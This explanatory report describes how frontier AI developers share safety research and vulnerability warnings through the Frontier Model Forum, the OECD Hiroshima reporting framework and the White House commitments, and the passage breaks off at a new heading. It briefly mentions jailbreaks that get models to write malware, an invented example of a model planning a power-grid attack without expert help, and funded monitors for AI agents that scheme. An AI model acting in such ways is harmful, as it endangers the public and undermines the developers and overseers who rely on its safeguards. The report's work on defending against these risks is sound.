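# How companies share research and warnings about systemic AI risks through industry associations and academic societies

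## Why some AI risks are beyond a single company, and what sharing can do about them

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) share part of what they learn about its dangers with competitors, university researchers and governments. They exchange testing methods, safety research and warnings about flaws in their models. They do most of this without being legally required to, through their own research units, industry associations and academic societies.

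Sharing matters because a single company's precautions cannot remove some AI risks. These systemic risks are risks of large-scale harm that spreads across companies, sectors or society. An AI developer can repair its own model and still leave the public exposed, because competitors' models have the same flaw or because users can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. The companies most concerned are frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write text, produce software and handle many other tasks.

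### What makes a risk systemic

The European Union's AI Act gives "systemic risk" a narrower, legal meaning. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines it as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer of a model to the businesses that build products on it. The resulting duties apply to few companies. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the Act, assumed there would be about 5 to 15.

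*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses "systemic risks" in almost the opposite sense to EU law, to mean risks that arise from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and social structures rather than directly from what models can do. Help with making a biological weapon can count as a systemic risk in EU law, but the report classifies it as malicious use. For cooperation between companies, how a risk gets past a single firm's precautions matters more than what the risk is called.

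One such risk is correlated failure, in which models from different companies make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both got it wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions on one public leaderboard, pairs of models agreed about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because exam questions often contain one especially tempting wrong answer, and sharing a mistake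 on an exam does not show that models share a security flaw.

The consequences look more serious in a job market that Kim and colleagues simulated, in which every employer interviews the top quarter of the same applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently and at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, around 20% got none.

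Correlated failures also weaken defence in depth, a common safety design in which developers stack several safeguards so that one catches what another misses. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that such designs rely on components that fail under different conditions. A company that uses a competitor's model to check its own may therefore get less protection than it expects. When many hospitals, banks and schools build on the same few models, a single fault can also affect all of them at once.

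Someone who wants to misuse AI for a cyberattack and is refused by one model can try another, so the public's protection depends on the least protected model that is capable enough for the job. Company policies can make this worse. Bengio and colleagues report that some developers define the risk they will tolerate as the danger a new model adds to what existing models already pose. By that measure, one careless release makes later releases of similar models look more acceptable.

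Finally, competition can weaken precautions. A developer that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one, and it gains little financially from the testing because many of the harms prevented would have fallen on people who aren't its customers. Several leading developers have still voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence on how well these work over time.

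### The channels, and what "informal" means

Companies share knowledge about these risks through three main channels. A company's research unit can publish a finding, pass it privately to a competitor's staff or run tests jointly with them. Companies also fund and join industry associations to pursue shared aims. The main one in this field is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Researchers also join academic societies, which publish journals and run conferences and working groups where employees of rival companies meet each other and university scientists.

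*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a legal paper, compares working through an intermediary such as the Forum with direct dealings between two laboratories. An intermediary suits general principles, joint policy statements and some information sharing, while direct dealings allow binding commitments and a hands-on exchange of expertise. The paper lists joint safety tests, pooled computing power and an agreement to pause development when a model crosses a safety threshold among the things companies could do together. Academic publication reaches the widest audience, but that audience includes attackers, so it is a poor way to share a working jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

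Most of this exchange is informal, meaning that companies take part voluntarily, no authority penalises those that stay silent, and outsiders seldom see what they share. An informal exchange can still rest on a signed document, as the Forum's does. Some information is public. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, launched in February 2025, invites companies to describe how they manage risk, and its first round produced 25 reports. These reports describe a company's practices, but a competitor's engineers need more specific information to fix a particular vulnerability.

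Written rules leave companies wide discretion over what they share. The EU's code contains a "Principle of Cooperation", under which signatories recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and the possible need for agreements to share information, but it appears in the recitals, not among the numbered commitments. Companies' own safety policies can be just as loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Microsoft's policy 10% on whether it specifies what the company will share with which industry peers and governments. The policy names the Forum as a partner but contains few specific commitments. The score covers only the written policy, and Microsoft may share more in practice.

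### Sharing, reporting and response

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief the Frontier Model Forum published in May 2026, uses four criteria to distinguish these three activities, which people often treat as one.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
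| Direction | Between all participants | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Joint learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containing the harm and repairing the damage |
| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The company's own teams and those affected |

Suppose a developer's staff discover a jailbreak that makes a model write malicious software. Telling their counterparts at other companies is information sharing. If criminals have already used the jailbreak to shut down a power grid, blocking it and limiting the damage is incident response, and formally notifying a regulator is incident reporting. The law usually requires companies to notify the regulator, but warning competitors is voluntary.

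The distinction matters most for near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A jailbreak that staff find and close before anyone exploits it leads to none of these, so other companies will learn of it only if someone volunteers the information. The Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary channels suit such events better than mandatory ones, because companies share less when they fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive position. It also warns against rules that would make taking part in an exchange trigger a duty to report. The reasoning is plausible, but the Forum's members would carry the reporting duties and have an interest in keeping them narrow. Two days after the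 brief appeared, the Forum told a workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting (slides published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026).

Governments have not filled the gap. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a November 2026 assessment, found that fewer than 30% of the countries examined had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

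*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 76 specialists judged 27 measures against four kinds of systemic risk. Between 70% and 91%, depending on the risk, agreed that incident reporting and the sharing of security information would reduce it effectively. The survey treated the two as a single measure and told respondents to assume that the law required it, companies carried it out well and competent regulators oversaw it. The result is therefore an opinion about a mandatory scheme and offers little support for a voluntary one.

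### When companies lack knowledge

To see what a warning can achieve, suppose five companies, A to E, have the same flaw in their models from day 0. Working alone, they would discover it on days 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and each would need 5 days to fix it. One company-day of exposure means one company's model stays vulnerable for one day.

| Company | Finds the flaw alone | Fix without sharing | Fix if A tells everyone | Fix if E is outside the group |
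|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Day 10 | Day 15 | Day 15 | Day 15 |
| B | Day 20 | Day 25 | Day 15 | Day 15 |
| C | Day 30 | Day 35 | Day 15 | Day 15 |
| D | Day 40 | Day 45 | Day 15 | Day 15 |
| E | Day 50 | Day 55 | Day 15 | Day 55 |
| Company-days of exposure | | 175 | 75 | 115 |

One message from A removes 100 of the 175 company-days. If E does not belong to the group, the total still falls to 115, which helps people who use the models of A to D. But it changes little for an attacker who can switch models, because a vulnerable one remains available until day 55, the same day as without any sharing. Real groups do leave companies out. The Forum's six members all belong to American firms, while Bengio and colleagues cite a count in which 24.2% of the notable AI models of 2024 came from China.

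The example also shows why companies may keep quiet. A's own model is vulnerable for 15 days whether or not it warns the others, so only its competitors benefit from the warning. E benefits the most, avoiding 40 days of vulnerability, and contributes nothing. Benefiting from others' contributions while contributing little is called free riding. If new flaws keep appearing and different companies find them first, each company has a reason to share its warnings so that it will receive warnings from others later. A company that usually finds flaws first has less reason to share, and one that fears a leak or a lawsuit has even less.

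### When companies lack a reason to act

Companies sometimes fail to adopt a safeguard even when they all know it would help. In a second invented example, a company that adopts a safeguard loses 4 units, in money or delay, and each of five companies, including the adopter, gains 2, perhaps because a disaster that would discredit the whole industry becomes less likely. A company that acts alone ends up 2 worse off. If all five act, each gains 10 and loses 4, which leaves it 6 better off than if nobody had acted. But once four have adopted the safeguard, the fifth ends up 8 better off by holding out and only 6 by joining. Whatever the others do, each company is 2 better off if it doesn't adopt the safeguard, so none does, and sharing all their information about it would not change these payoffs.

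Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, called this a collective action problem, in which all would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it would benefit from not cooperating. They expected it to appear as a race to the bottom on safety. One company cuts its safety spending to move faster, its competitors fall behind and cut theirs to catch up, and they all end up in much the same positions as before, but with riskier products.

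Their model states when cooperation pays. Let *p* be the probability, in one company's estimate, that the others will cooperate. Its payoff is *a* if everyone cooperates, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it alone holds out and *d* if nobody cooperates. Cooperation is then rational if

*p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p*·*c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*.

If the four competitors move as a bloc, the safeguard example has *a* = 6, *b* = −2, *c* = 8 and *d* = 0. The left side is then 8*p* − 2 and the right side is 8*p*. Holding out is better by 2 for any *p*, so a company that looks only at these payoffs would hold out even if it trusted the others completely.

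The payoffs have to change first. Suppose that customers or regulators would make a lone holdout lose 3, which lowers *c* from 8 to 5. Cooperating is now the better choice if 8*p* − 2 is greater than 5*p*, that is, if *p* is above two thirds. Information then becomes useful again, because proof that the others have adopted the safeguard can raise a company's confidence above that threshold. Joint research could also change the payoffs. If it cut the cost of the safeguard from 4 to 1, each company would gain by adopting it even if the others did not. Askell and colleagues add that cooperation is easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly rather than once, because a company that breaks its word can expect the others to retaliate.

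The three worked at OpenAI when they wrote this, and they were open about its weakest assumption, that being first brings a real advantage. In many markets later entrants do better, and there the pressure to cut corners is lower. They also asked why drug companies, which also gain from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety. They answered that regulation, liability and the market make those companies bear more of the cost of their failures.

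Anthropic's recent change to its safety policy fits this argument. In February 2026 the company, which develops the Claude models, rewrote the policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the earlier policy had presented some measures as Anthropic's own commitments that the new one only recommends to the whole industry. One recommendation is that developers of sufficiently capable models should make a strong argument that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic promises to promote these recommendations but does not commit to following them on its own. It does keep a separate list of unilateral commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, still opens with recommendations for the industry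 and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Companies in this position could promise one another to act together, as they would in the agreed pause on Felstead's list. But the public often gains when competitors fail to cooperate, as customers do in a price war, and an agreement between rivals to hold back their products can conflict with antitrust law.

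## What companies report about their cooperation: the Hiroshima Process and the White House commitments

Outsiders learn about these exchanges mainly from what the companies choose to publish, much of which comes from two voluntary schemes that began in 2023. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers and later invited companies to describe how they apply it. The White House obtained written commitments from leading AI companies, and researchers have since checked these against the companies' public record.

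### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency. In their *Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* of 30 October 2023, the G7 leaders told ministers to complete a wider policy framework by the end of the year, in cooperation with the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. For companies, the main result was a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The OECD lists risk assessment, risk management, incident reporting and information sharing among the areas the actions cover.

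In 2024 the G7, under Italy's presidency, asked the OECD to find a way to monitor who applied the code. The OECD designed a questionnaire with help from some of the companies that would later answer it. Its page *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, NEC, NTT and OpenAI among the members of the OECD's task force. Meta and Mistral AI filed no report in the first round.

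The questionnaire opened in February 2025 to organisations that develop advanced AI systems, provided they came from an eligible jurisdiction. Participants ranged from Google to a preparatory school in South Korea. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process) estimates that answering takes 3 to 4 hours. The form has seven sections:

1. identifying and evaluating risks
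2. managing risks and information security
3. public reporting on advanced AI systems
4. governance and the handling of incidents
5. ways to show that content came from AI
6. research and investment in safety
7. the use of AI for human and global interests

The last question in the first section deals most directly with risks that one company cannot remove. It asks how an organisation collaborates "with relevant stakeholders across sectors to assess and adopt risk mitigation measures", particularly for systemic risks, but does not define "sectors" or "systemic risks". Later questions cover how the organisation shares evaluation results, vulnerabilities, incidents and research.

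Two rules limit what readers can learn from the answers. Organisations must leave out confidential information, which would normally include an unrepaired flaw that one company has described to another, so a company may have sent warnings even if its report contains no example of one. The OECD also publishes the answers without verifying them, so readers have only a company's word that it shares information.

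### What seven companies answered

Seven reports from April 2025, all titled *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*, show how differently companies understood the question. Four are from Japanese companies (NTT and SoftBank in telecommunications, NEC and Fujitsu in technology), and three are from the American developers Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

| Company | Answer to the systemic-risk question | Own units named in the report | Outside bodies named in the report |
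|---|---|---|---|
| NTT | In-house AI risk and legal specialists join a project if it shows a systemic risk | AI risk management office | International standards committee on AI; industry and academic groups without names |
| NEC | Divisions follow internal guidelines and update them with feedback | Research and development division, laboratories worldwide | AI Governance Association, Japan Data Scientist Society |
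| Fujitsu | AI risk assessment forms part of quality control, with cooperation across divisions | Fujitsu Research | AI4People Institute, Global Partnership on AI, several universities |
| SoftBank | Departments hold review meetings; an ethics committee includes outside experts | Security incident team, "Red Team" | Industry organisations without names |
| Anthropic | A pointer to a section of its own website | None | Frontier Model Forum |
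| Google | Work with the Frontier Model Forum, Partnership on AI, MLCommons and Coalition for Secure AI | AI Red Team, Threat Intelligence Group | Also the content-labelling coalition C2PA, Thorn and the UK AI Safety Institute |
| OpenAI | Child safety, elections, impact research and work with governments | Safety systems teams | Frontier Model Forum, MLCommons, Coalition for Secure AI, C2PA, Thorn, ROOST, US and UK AI safety institutes |

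The reports also vary in length. *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study for the Brookings Institution by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), lists Anthropic's report at 10 pages, NTT's at 12, OpenAI's at 30 and Microsoft's, the longest of the first round, at 60.

The Japanese companies wrote mostly about their own organisations. Fujitsu seems to have taken "across sectors" to mean across its own divisions, and NEC mentions only internal stakeholders. The question's loose wording may partly explain this. In interviews with companies that had filed reports, the OECD found that organisations often use terms such as "safety" and "robustness" differently, and it proposed a shared glossary.

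A company that answers a question by describing its internal procedures may still work with others. Elsewhere in its report, Fujitsu describes a tool, developed with Ben-Gurion University, that checks language models for more than 7,700 vulnerabilities. Fujitsu was also a founding member of the AI4People Institute, a European forum on AI ethics, and has supplied two members of the institute's scientific committee. NEC contributes to a guideline on the quality of machine learning and cites its long record of publishing at academic conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. Neither company connects these links to outside research with a systemic risk.

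NTT endorses cooperation on AI risk but gives few details of how it cooperates. A leaflet for the University of Tokyo's *Practical AI Governance from the Hiroshima AI Process* (2025) quotes the company saying that managing AI risk "is not a competitive area but a collaborative one". In its own report, NTT answers separate questions about how it shares vulnerability information and how it shares research with the same sentence, saying that it passes information to governments, industry, academic institutions and other AI providers "as appropriate". A competitor could not tell from this what NTT would share with it, or when.

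Google and OpenAI name many more associations. Google cites Partnership on AI, which brings companies together with academics and civil society, and MLCommons, an engineering consortium that develops standard tests for AI, called benchmarks. Google also helped found the Coalition for Secure AI in 2024, along with Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and others, to pool security research and tools. Both Google and Anthropic mention an agreement between Frontier Model Forum members to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities. As an example of the Forum's work, Google says that the Forum's publications refer to and support Google's research. Google gives no example in that answer of changing a safeguard because of something another member told it.

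Of the seven, only OpenAI names particular risks in reply to the systemic-risk question. It describes work to combat child sexual abuse images and election interference, and research on whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Child sexual abuse material fits the idea of a systemic risk quite well, because one company's filter doesn't block images that people make with another company's model. In 2024, OpenAI and other companies adopted child-safety principles from Thorn, a non-profit organisation. OpenAI also runs Thorn's detection software on every image that users upload or its models generate. This is the clearest example in the seven answers of a company using a safeguard that an outside body developed for many companies.

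There is less evidence of competitors warning one another. In its section on managing risk, OpenAI mentions spear phishing, which uses deceptive messages aimed at chosen people, and writes that it adapts its defences to such threats "while sharing insights with other AI labs". It does not name the labs, describe the insights or report any response.

NTT comes closest to describing a change that followed from outside advice. It says it revises its definitions of AI risk and its procedures in light of international discussions, industry groups and academic exchanges, but it doesn't say which group prompted a revision or what changed. SoftBank describes a more practical response, though only as a possibility. It says it may revise its security measures immediately after an urgent vulnerability warning from a government agency or industry organisation. In their answers to the systemic-risk question,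 none of the seven companies describes a case in which one developer's finding led another to fix a problem.

All seven companies answered "yes" when the form asked whether they use incident reports, including other organisations' reports, to identify risks. They said less about the reports they share themselves. NEC reports incidents to the customers concerned and adds "Not publicly shared". NTT planned to discuss cases in meetings within its own group, and SoftBank reported that it had had no incidents to share. Fujitsu publishes vulnerabilities in its products and reports to authorities when necessary. If many companies rely on others' incident reports and few publish their own, that is a mild form of free riding. The answers don't show whether this is happening, because companies may share much more through private channels such as the Forum's.

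### The OECD's analysis and the 2026 version

*Shaping trustworthy AI*, the OECD's first analysis, covers the first 19 reports and offers another reason why the Japanese answers focus on the companies' internal work. It found that companies with many consumers often publish detailed information about their systems, while companies that sell to other businesses tend to give it privately to their clients. NEC and Fujitsu both say they sell mainly to businesses. When such a company finds a flaw, it may promptly tell its customers but not its competitors.

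The same article concluded that larger companies often concentrate on systemic risks, such as societal bias and large-scale misuse, and smaller organisations on the risks of their own sector. This use of "systemic" covers more than risks that one company's precautions can't prevent, since a developer can reduce some bias in its own model without help. The article also found that incident management was becoming more open, with several companies exchanging information about threats.

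*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), the OECD's fuller study, examined 20 organisations. In an accompanying press release, the OECD (2025) reported that many of them were developing more sophisticated ways to find and reduce risks, including simulating attacks and using AI tools to examine model behaviour. These findings rest on what the organisations wrote about themselves, and the OECD had no measure of whether any practice reduced harm.

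Participants told the OECD that completing the form had helped them coordinate internally, clarify who was responsible for what and compare themselves with others. Such comparison could spread good practice, because an engineer or compliance officer can copy an idea from a competitor's answers. Participants also wanted the OECD to arrange discussions where they could exchange practices, which suggests that publishing the reports had not produced much exchange by itself. The study for Brookings also found the process valuable to companies, but concluded that the form's flexibility made reports hard to compare and left it unclear who should use them and for what.

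The OECD tested a revised form in early 2026 and launched version 2.0 later that year. According to IT-Online, a South African news site, the new version is shorter and has a better interface, partly to attract small and medium-sized companies. It is open to organisations that use or supply AI systems as well as those that develop them. The OECD also aligned the questions with several other risk-management schemes, and it invites organisations to update their reports every year. More than 50 companies had promised to take part by the launch.

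By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 35 reports with a 2026 reporting period, compared with 25 in the first round. At least 15 of the original organisations had filed again, including Anthropic, Fujitsu, Microsoft, NEC, NTT and OpenAI. Amazon and SoftBank had not. Ten of the 35 came from France, which had none in the first round, and one was from RATP, the Paris transport operator. No Chinese organisation reported in either round, so the reports don't cover one of the main groups of frontier developers.

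Version 2.0 has therefore widened participation more than it has improved the evidence. Organisations that use a model are useful to hear from because they may be the first to notice a fault that affects many of its customers, but usually only the developer can fix it. The OECD still doesn't verify answers or allow confidential information. Participants can now receive recognition under a HAIP brand, but the OECD warns that this neither endorses their practices nor certifies that they follow the code.

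### What companies did about their White House commitments

The White House commitments gave researchers more specific promises to check. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made them in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce, followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Each company accepted eight commitments. The second was to share information with other companies and governments about safety concerns, dangerous or newly emerging capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards. The White House did not set up a system to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments.

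*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, based on the commitments' wording, and scored each of the 16 companies 1 or 0 on every indicator. A company scored 1 if its own public documents contained enough evidence by 31 December 2024. Leaks, journalism and outside analysis did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

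The average company scored 53.3%. OpenAI had the highest score, 83.3%, and Apple, which had had the least time, the lowest, 13.3%. Four of the indicators concerned sharing:

| Indicator | Companies that earned the point | Share of the 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum or other mechanism for sharing information | 16 | 100% |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 | 56.3% |
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism that shares information on risks | 7 | 43.8% |
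| Shares information with government | 2 | 12.5% |

The perfect score in the first row is the least informative, because every company earned it by belonging to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a large group that NIST set up to work on AI safety. Wang and colleagues found no clear evidence that members used the consortium to share information about risks, so they did not count it toward the second point, which required a forum that does. Seven companies earned that point, mostly by belonging to the Frontier Model Forum.

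To credit a company with sharing information with government, the researchers required evidence that it had given officials information that was not public. Selling AI systems to government departments or testifying to Congress was not enough. Only Anthropic and OpenAI qualified, because they had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models directly. Even so, they received the point for having these agreements, and it does not show what the institute learned or whether either company changed a model as a result.

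The low figures are best read as a measure of visible sharing, not as proof that companies kept quiet. Wang and colleagues gave zero both to companies that shared nothing and to companies that shared a great deal without publishing evidence of it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may lack permission to disclose what it has told a government or a competitor. Wang and colleagues also discuss an earlier journalistic inquiry with a similar result. In 2024, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, received six replies and found less evidence of progress on information sharing than on testing and watermarking.

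Even when a company has to keep a flaw secret, it can publish that a warning channel exists, what kinds of recipients it has and how many warnings were sent. Wang and colleagues argue that most companies could disclose more without harming their finances, reputation or security. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show they had been fulfilled, and that companies report on each promise, for example after six months.

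### Whether membership of the Forum made a difference

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. This comparison cannot establish that membership led companies to keep their promises. Membership could plausibly have had that effect, because the Forum has published technical reports partly to help companies carry out voluntary commitments.

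Some of the gap comes from the scoring itself, because Forum membership could earn a point. But the four sharing indicators can explain at most 10 percentage points of the 33.7-point gap. Each indicator is worth 3.3 points of the total, and every company earned one of the four, so members could have gained an advantage only on the other three.

Differences between the companies probably matter more. The Forum's members are large developers of advanced models, with staff to write safety documents and strong reasons to publish them. Several of the other companies mainly sell chips, data or business software, and some of the commitments suit them badly. Wang and colleagues cite a company that must protect its model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, although it largely does not develop models.

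All six members were also among the seven companies that signed first, in July 2023. Those seven averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories already worked in ways that matched the commitments. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the Forum, scored 36.7%. That weakens the idea that signing early was enough for a high score, but one company is too few to separate the effect of membership from the other differences between Inflection and companies like Google or Microsoft.

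A better test would compare the same company before and after it joined. Amazon and Meta became members in May 2024, almost a year after they made their commitments, so this comparison was possible in principle, but Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, at the end of 2024.

### Promises to share in company safety policies

A later rating by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI assessed companies' promises instead of their conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the safety policies that twelve companies have published for their most advanced models against 65 criteria. Anthropic's policy scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A policy that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve their policies a good deal by copying each other's commitments.

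Microsoft's policy scored 10% for its promises to share information with peers and governments, yet the company scored 73.3% overall on the White House commitments. These results are compatible because Wang and colleagues gave credit for belonging to a body that shares information, while the SaferAI researchers assessed what the company had committed to share. A company can be active in the Forum and still be free to withhold any particular warning.

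The SaferAI researchers found that the policies gave companies similar freedom throughout. Companies often write that they "may consider" a step or will take it "as appropriate", the phrase NTT used about sharing in its Hiroshima report. Some companies also weakened commitments from one version of a policy to the next without a clear explanation, and a company could drop a promise to warn competitors in the same way.

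Legal duties may make companies more cautious about what they promise. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates that framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to tell named competitors about every serious jailbreak within a week would give the authorities a clear standard to enforce, so a company takes on much less risk by promising to share information "where appropriate", though its competitors then learn much less about what to expect.

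## The Frontier Model Forum's confidential sharing agreement

Google and Anthropic wrote in their Hiroshima reports that members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities. The six members signed that agreement in March 2025. The Forum has since published which kinds of information the agreement covers and which uses it allows. In 2026 the Forum twice reported good results, but neither account describes an actual warning from one member to another.

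### How the Forum began and who runs it

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, the same month they made their commitments to the White House. Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the companies' joint announcement, lists three main tasks for the Forum's first year: identifying good safety practices, advancing safety research, and setting up secure ways for companies and governments to share information about AI risks. The companies also promised an advisory board with members from a range of backgrounds.

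Early press coverage was sceptical. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be…*, suggested that the group might become the industry's first true lobby. Futurism, a technology news site, called it mostly symbolic because no government could enforce its rules through fines or prosecutions, and noted that Meta was not a member. Meta and Amazon joined in May 2024. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they had first shown that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of including safety measures in their development.

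The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues. Its *Our mission* page states that it does not lobby, that members' fees fund it, and that an operating board of members' representatives oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. The page does not mention an advisory board. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), at least four of the six board members worked in policy or public affairs at their companies. Everyone on the board that oversees the exchange therefore works for a company that uses it.

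The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. It spent more than a third of its budget on administration in both years. It has still published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects such as testing models for biological risks and deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anyone can read these, including companies that are not members.

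### What the AI Safety Fund has paid for

In late 2023 the founding companies also helped set up the AI Safety Fund with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. The fund, worth $12 million according to the annual report, pays outside researchers to develop safety tests and study dangerous model behaviour. Many developers can use the same research instead of each paying to repeat it.

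The fund's first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients. One grantee, the biosecurity group SecureBio, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which uses 322 questions combining text and images to measure whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Company safety teams, regulators and academics can use it. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts for testing what models know about bacterial weapons. At the end of 2025 it had not released them, pending a review of whether publication would be dangerous.

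The second round gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Apollo Research is building monitors to detect AI agents that scheme, and Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. A University of Toronto project examines how sanctions regulate groups of interacting AI agents, which testing one model at a time would not show.

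The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, managed the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over, so an association of AI companies now awards grants for independent tests of those companies' models, and researchers who want another grant have some reason not to offend it. Nothing in the list of grantees suggests that the Forum has favoured harmless projects, and several grantees study failures that would embarrass its members.

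### What members may share and how they may use it

The Forum spent about a year working out the agreement with its members' technical experts and lawyers. It also arranged trial briefings, described in its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In these briefings, it helped notify researchers at the other companies about Anthropic's published research on several jailbreaks and OpenAI's published reports on people misusing its models. The companies were making these findings public anyway, but the agreement was meant to also cover information too sensitive to publish.

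It has three categories. The last column gives invented examples of what a member might send.

| Category | What it covers | Possible message |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks or training data that someone has tampered with | "This series of prompts gets our model to write working malware" |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and how they operate | "This group is using stolen passwords to reach our model's weights" |
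| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in weapons development, cyberattacks or acting without human control | "Our new model planned an attack on a power grid without expert help" |

The information must also concern dangers particular to frontier AI, and the Forum concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats. This focus leaves out much of what makes AI risk systemic. For example, if several companies' models all wrongly rejected the same job applicants, as in the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, the problem would not clearly fit any category, even though no single developer could solve it.

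Recipients may use what they learn only for nine safety and security purposes, which the Frontier Model Forum listed in its May 2026 brief. They may use it to detect attacks, monitor for misuse, look for the same weakness in their own systems and improve their safeguards. They may also use it to design safety tests, prepare for incidents, conduct safety research and write internal policies. Finally, they may use it to train a model, for instance by generating artificial examples that teach the model to refuse a new kind of dangerous request.

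This restriction protects the sender. Suppose a company warns that a new training method has made its model much better at finding weaknesses in software. Under the agreement, a competitor may use the warning to test its own model for the same dangerous ability, but may not copy the method to build a better programming assistant. The rule is hard to police because an engineer who reads the warning cannot forget it. The Forum has not published how it would detect a breach or what the consequences would be.

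The Forum describes the other arrangements only in outline. It built what it calls legal and technical architecture to let members speak candidly, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Its *Publications* page lists announcements and briefs about the agreement but not the agreement itself, so outsiders cannot tell whether members promise to share anything, or whether a member may send a warning to some members but not others.

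The Forum gives practical reasons for keeping the scope narrow. Defining a set of risks brings together the engineers who work on them and gives them information they can act on. With a vague mandate, members might flood each other with reports that lack context, or a serious warning might not reach anyone responsible for responding. Either failure would give companies less reason to keep taking part. The Forum also points out that channels for more general AI problems already exist.

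These reasons are sound for the engineers who handle the messages. But under a narrow agreement, a company can comply fully and still not disclose a risk that fits none of the categories.

### From one company's jailbreak to another's repair

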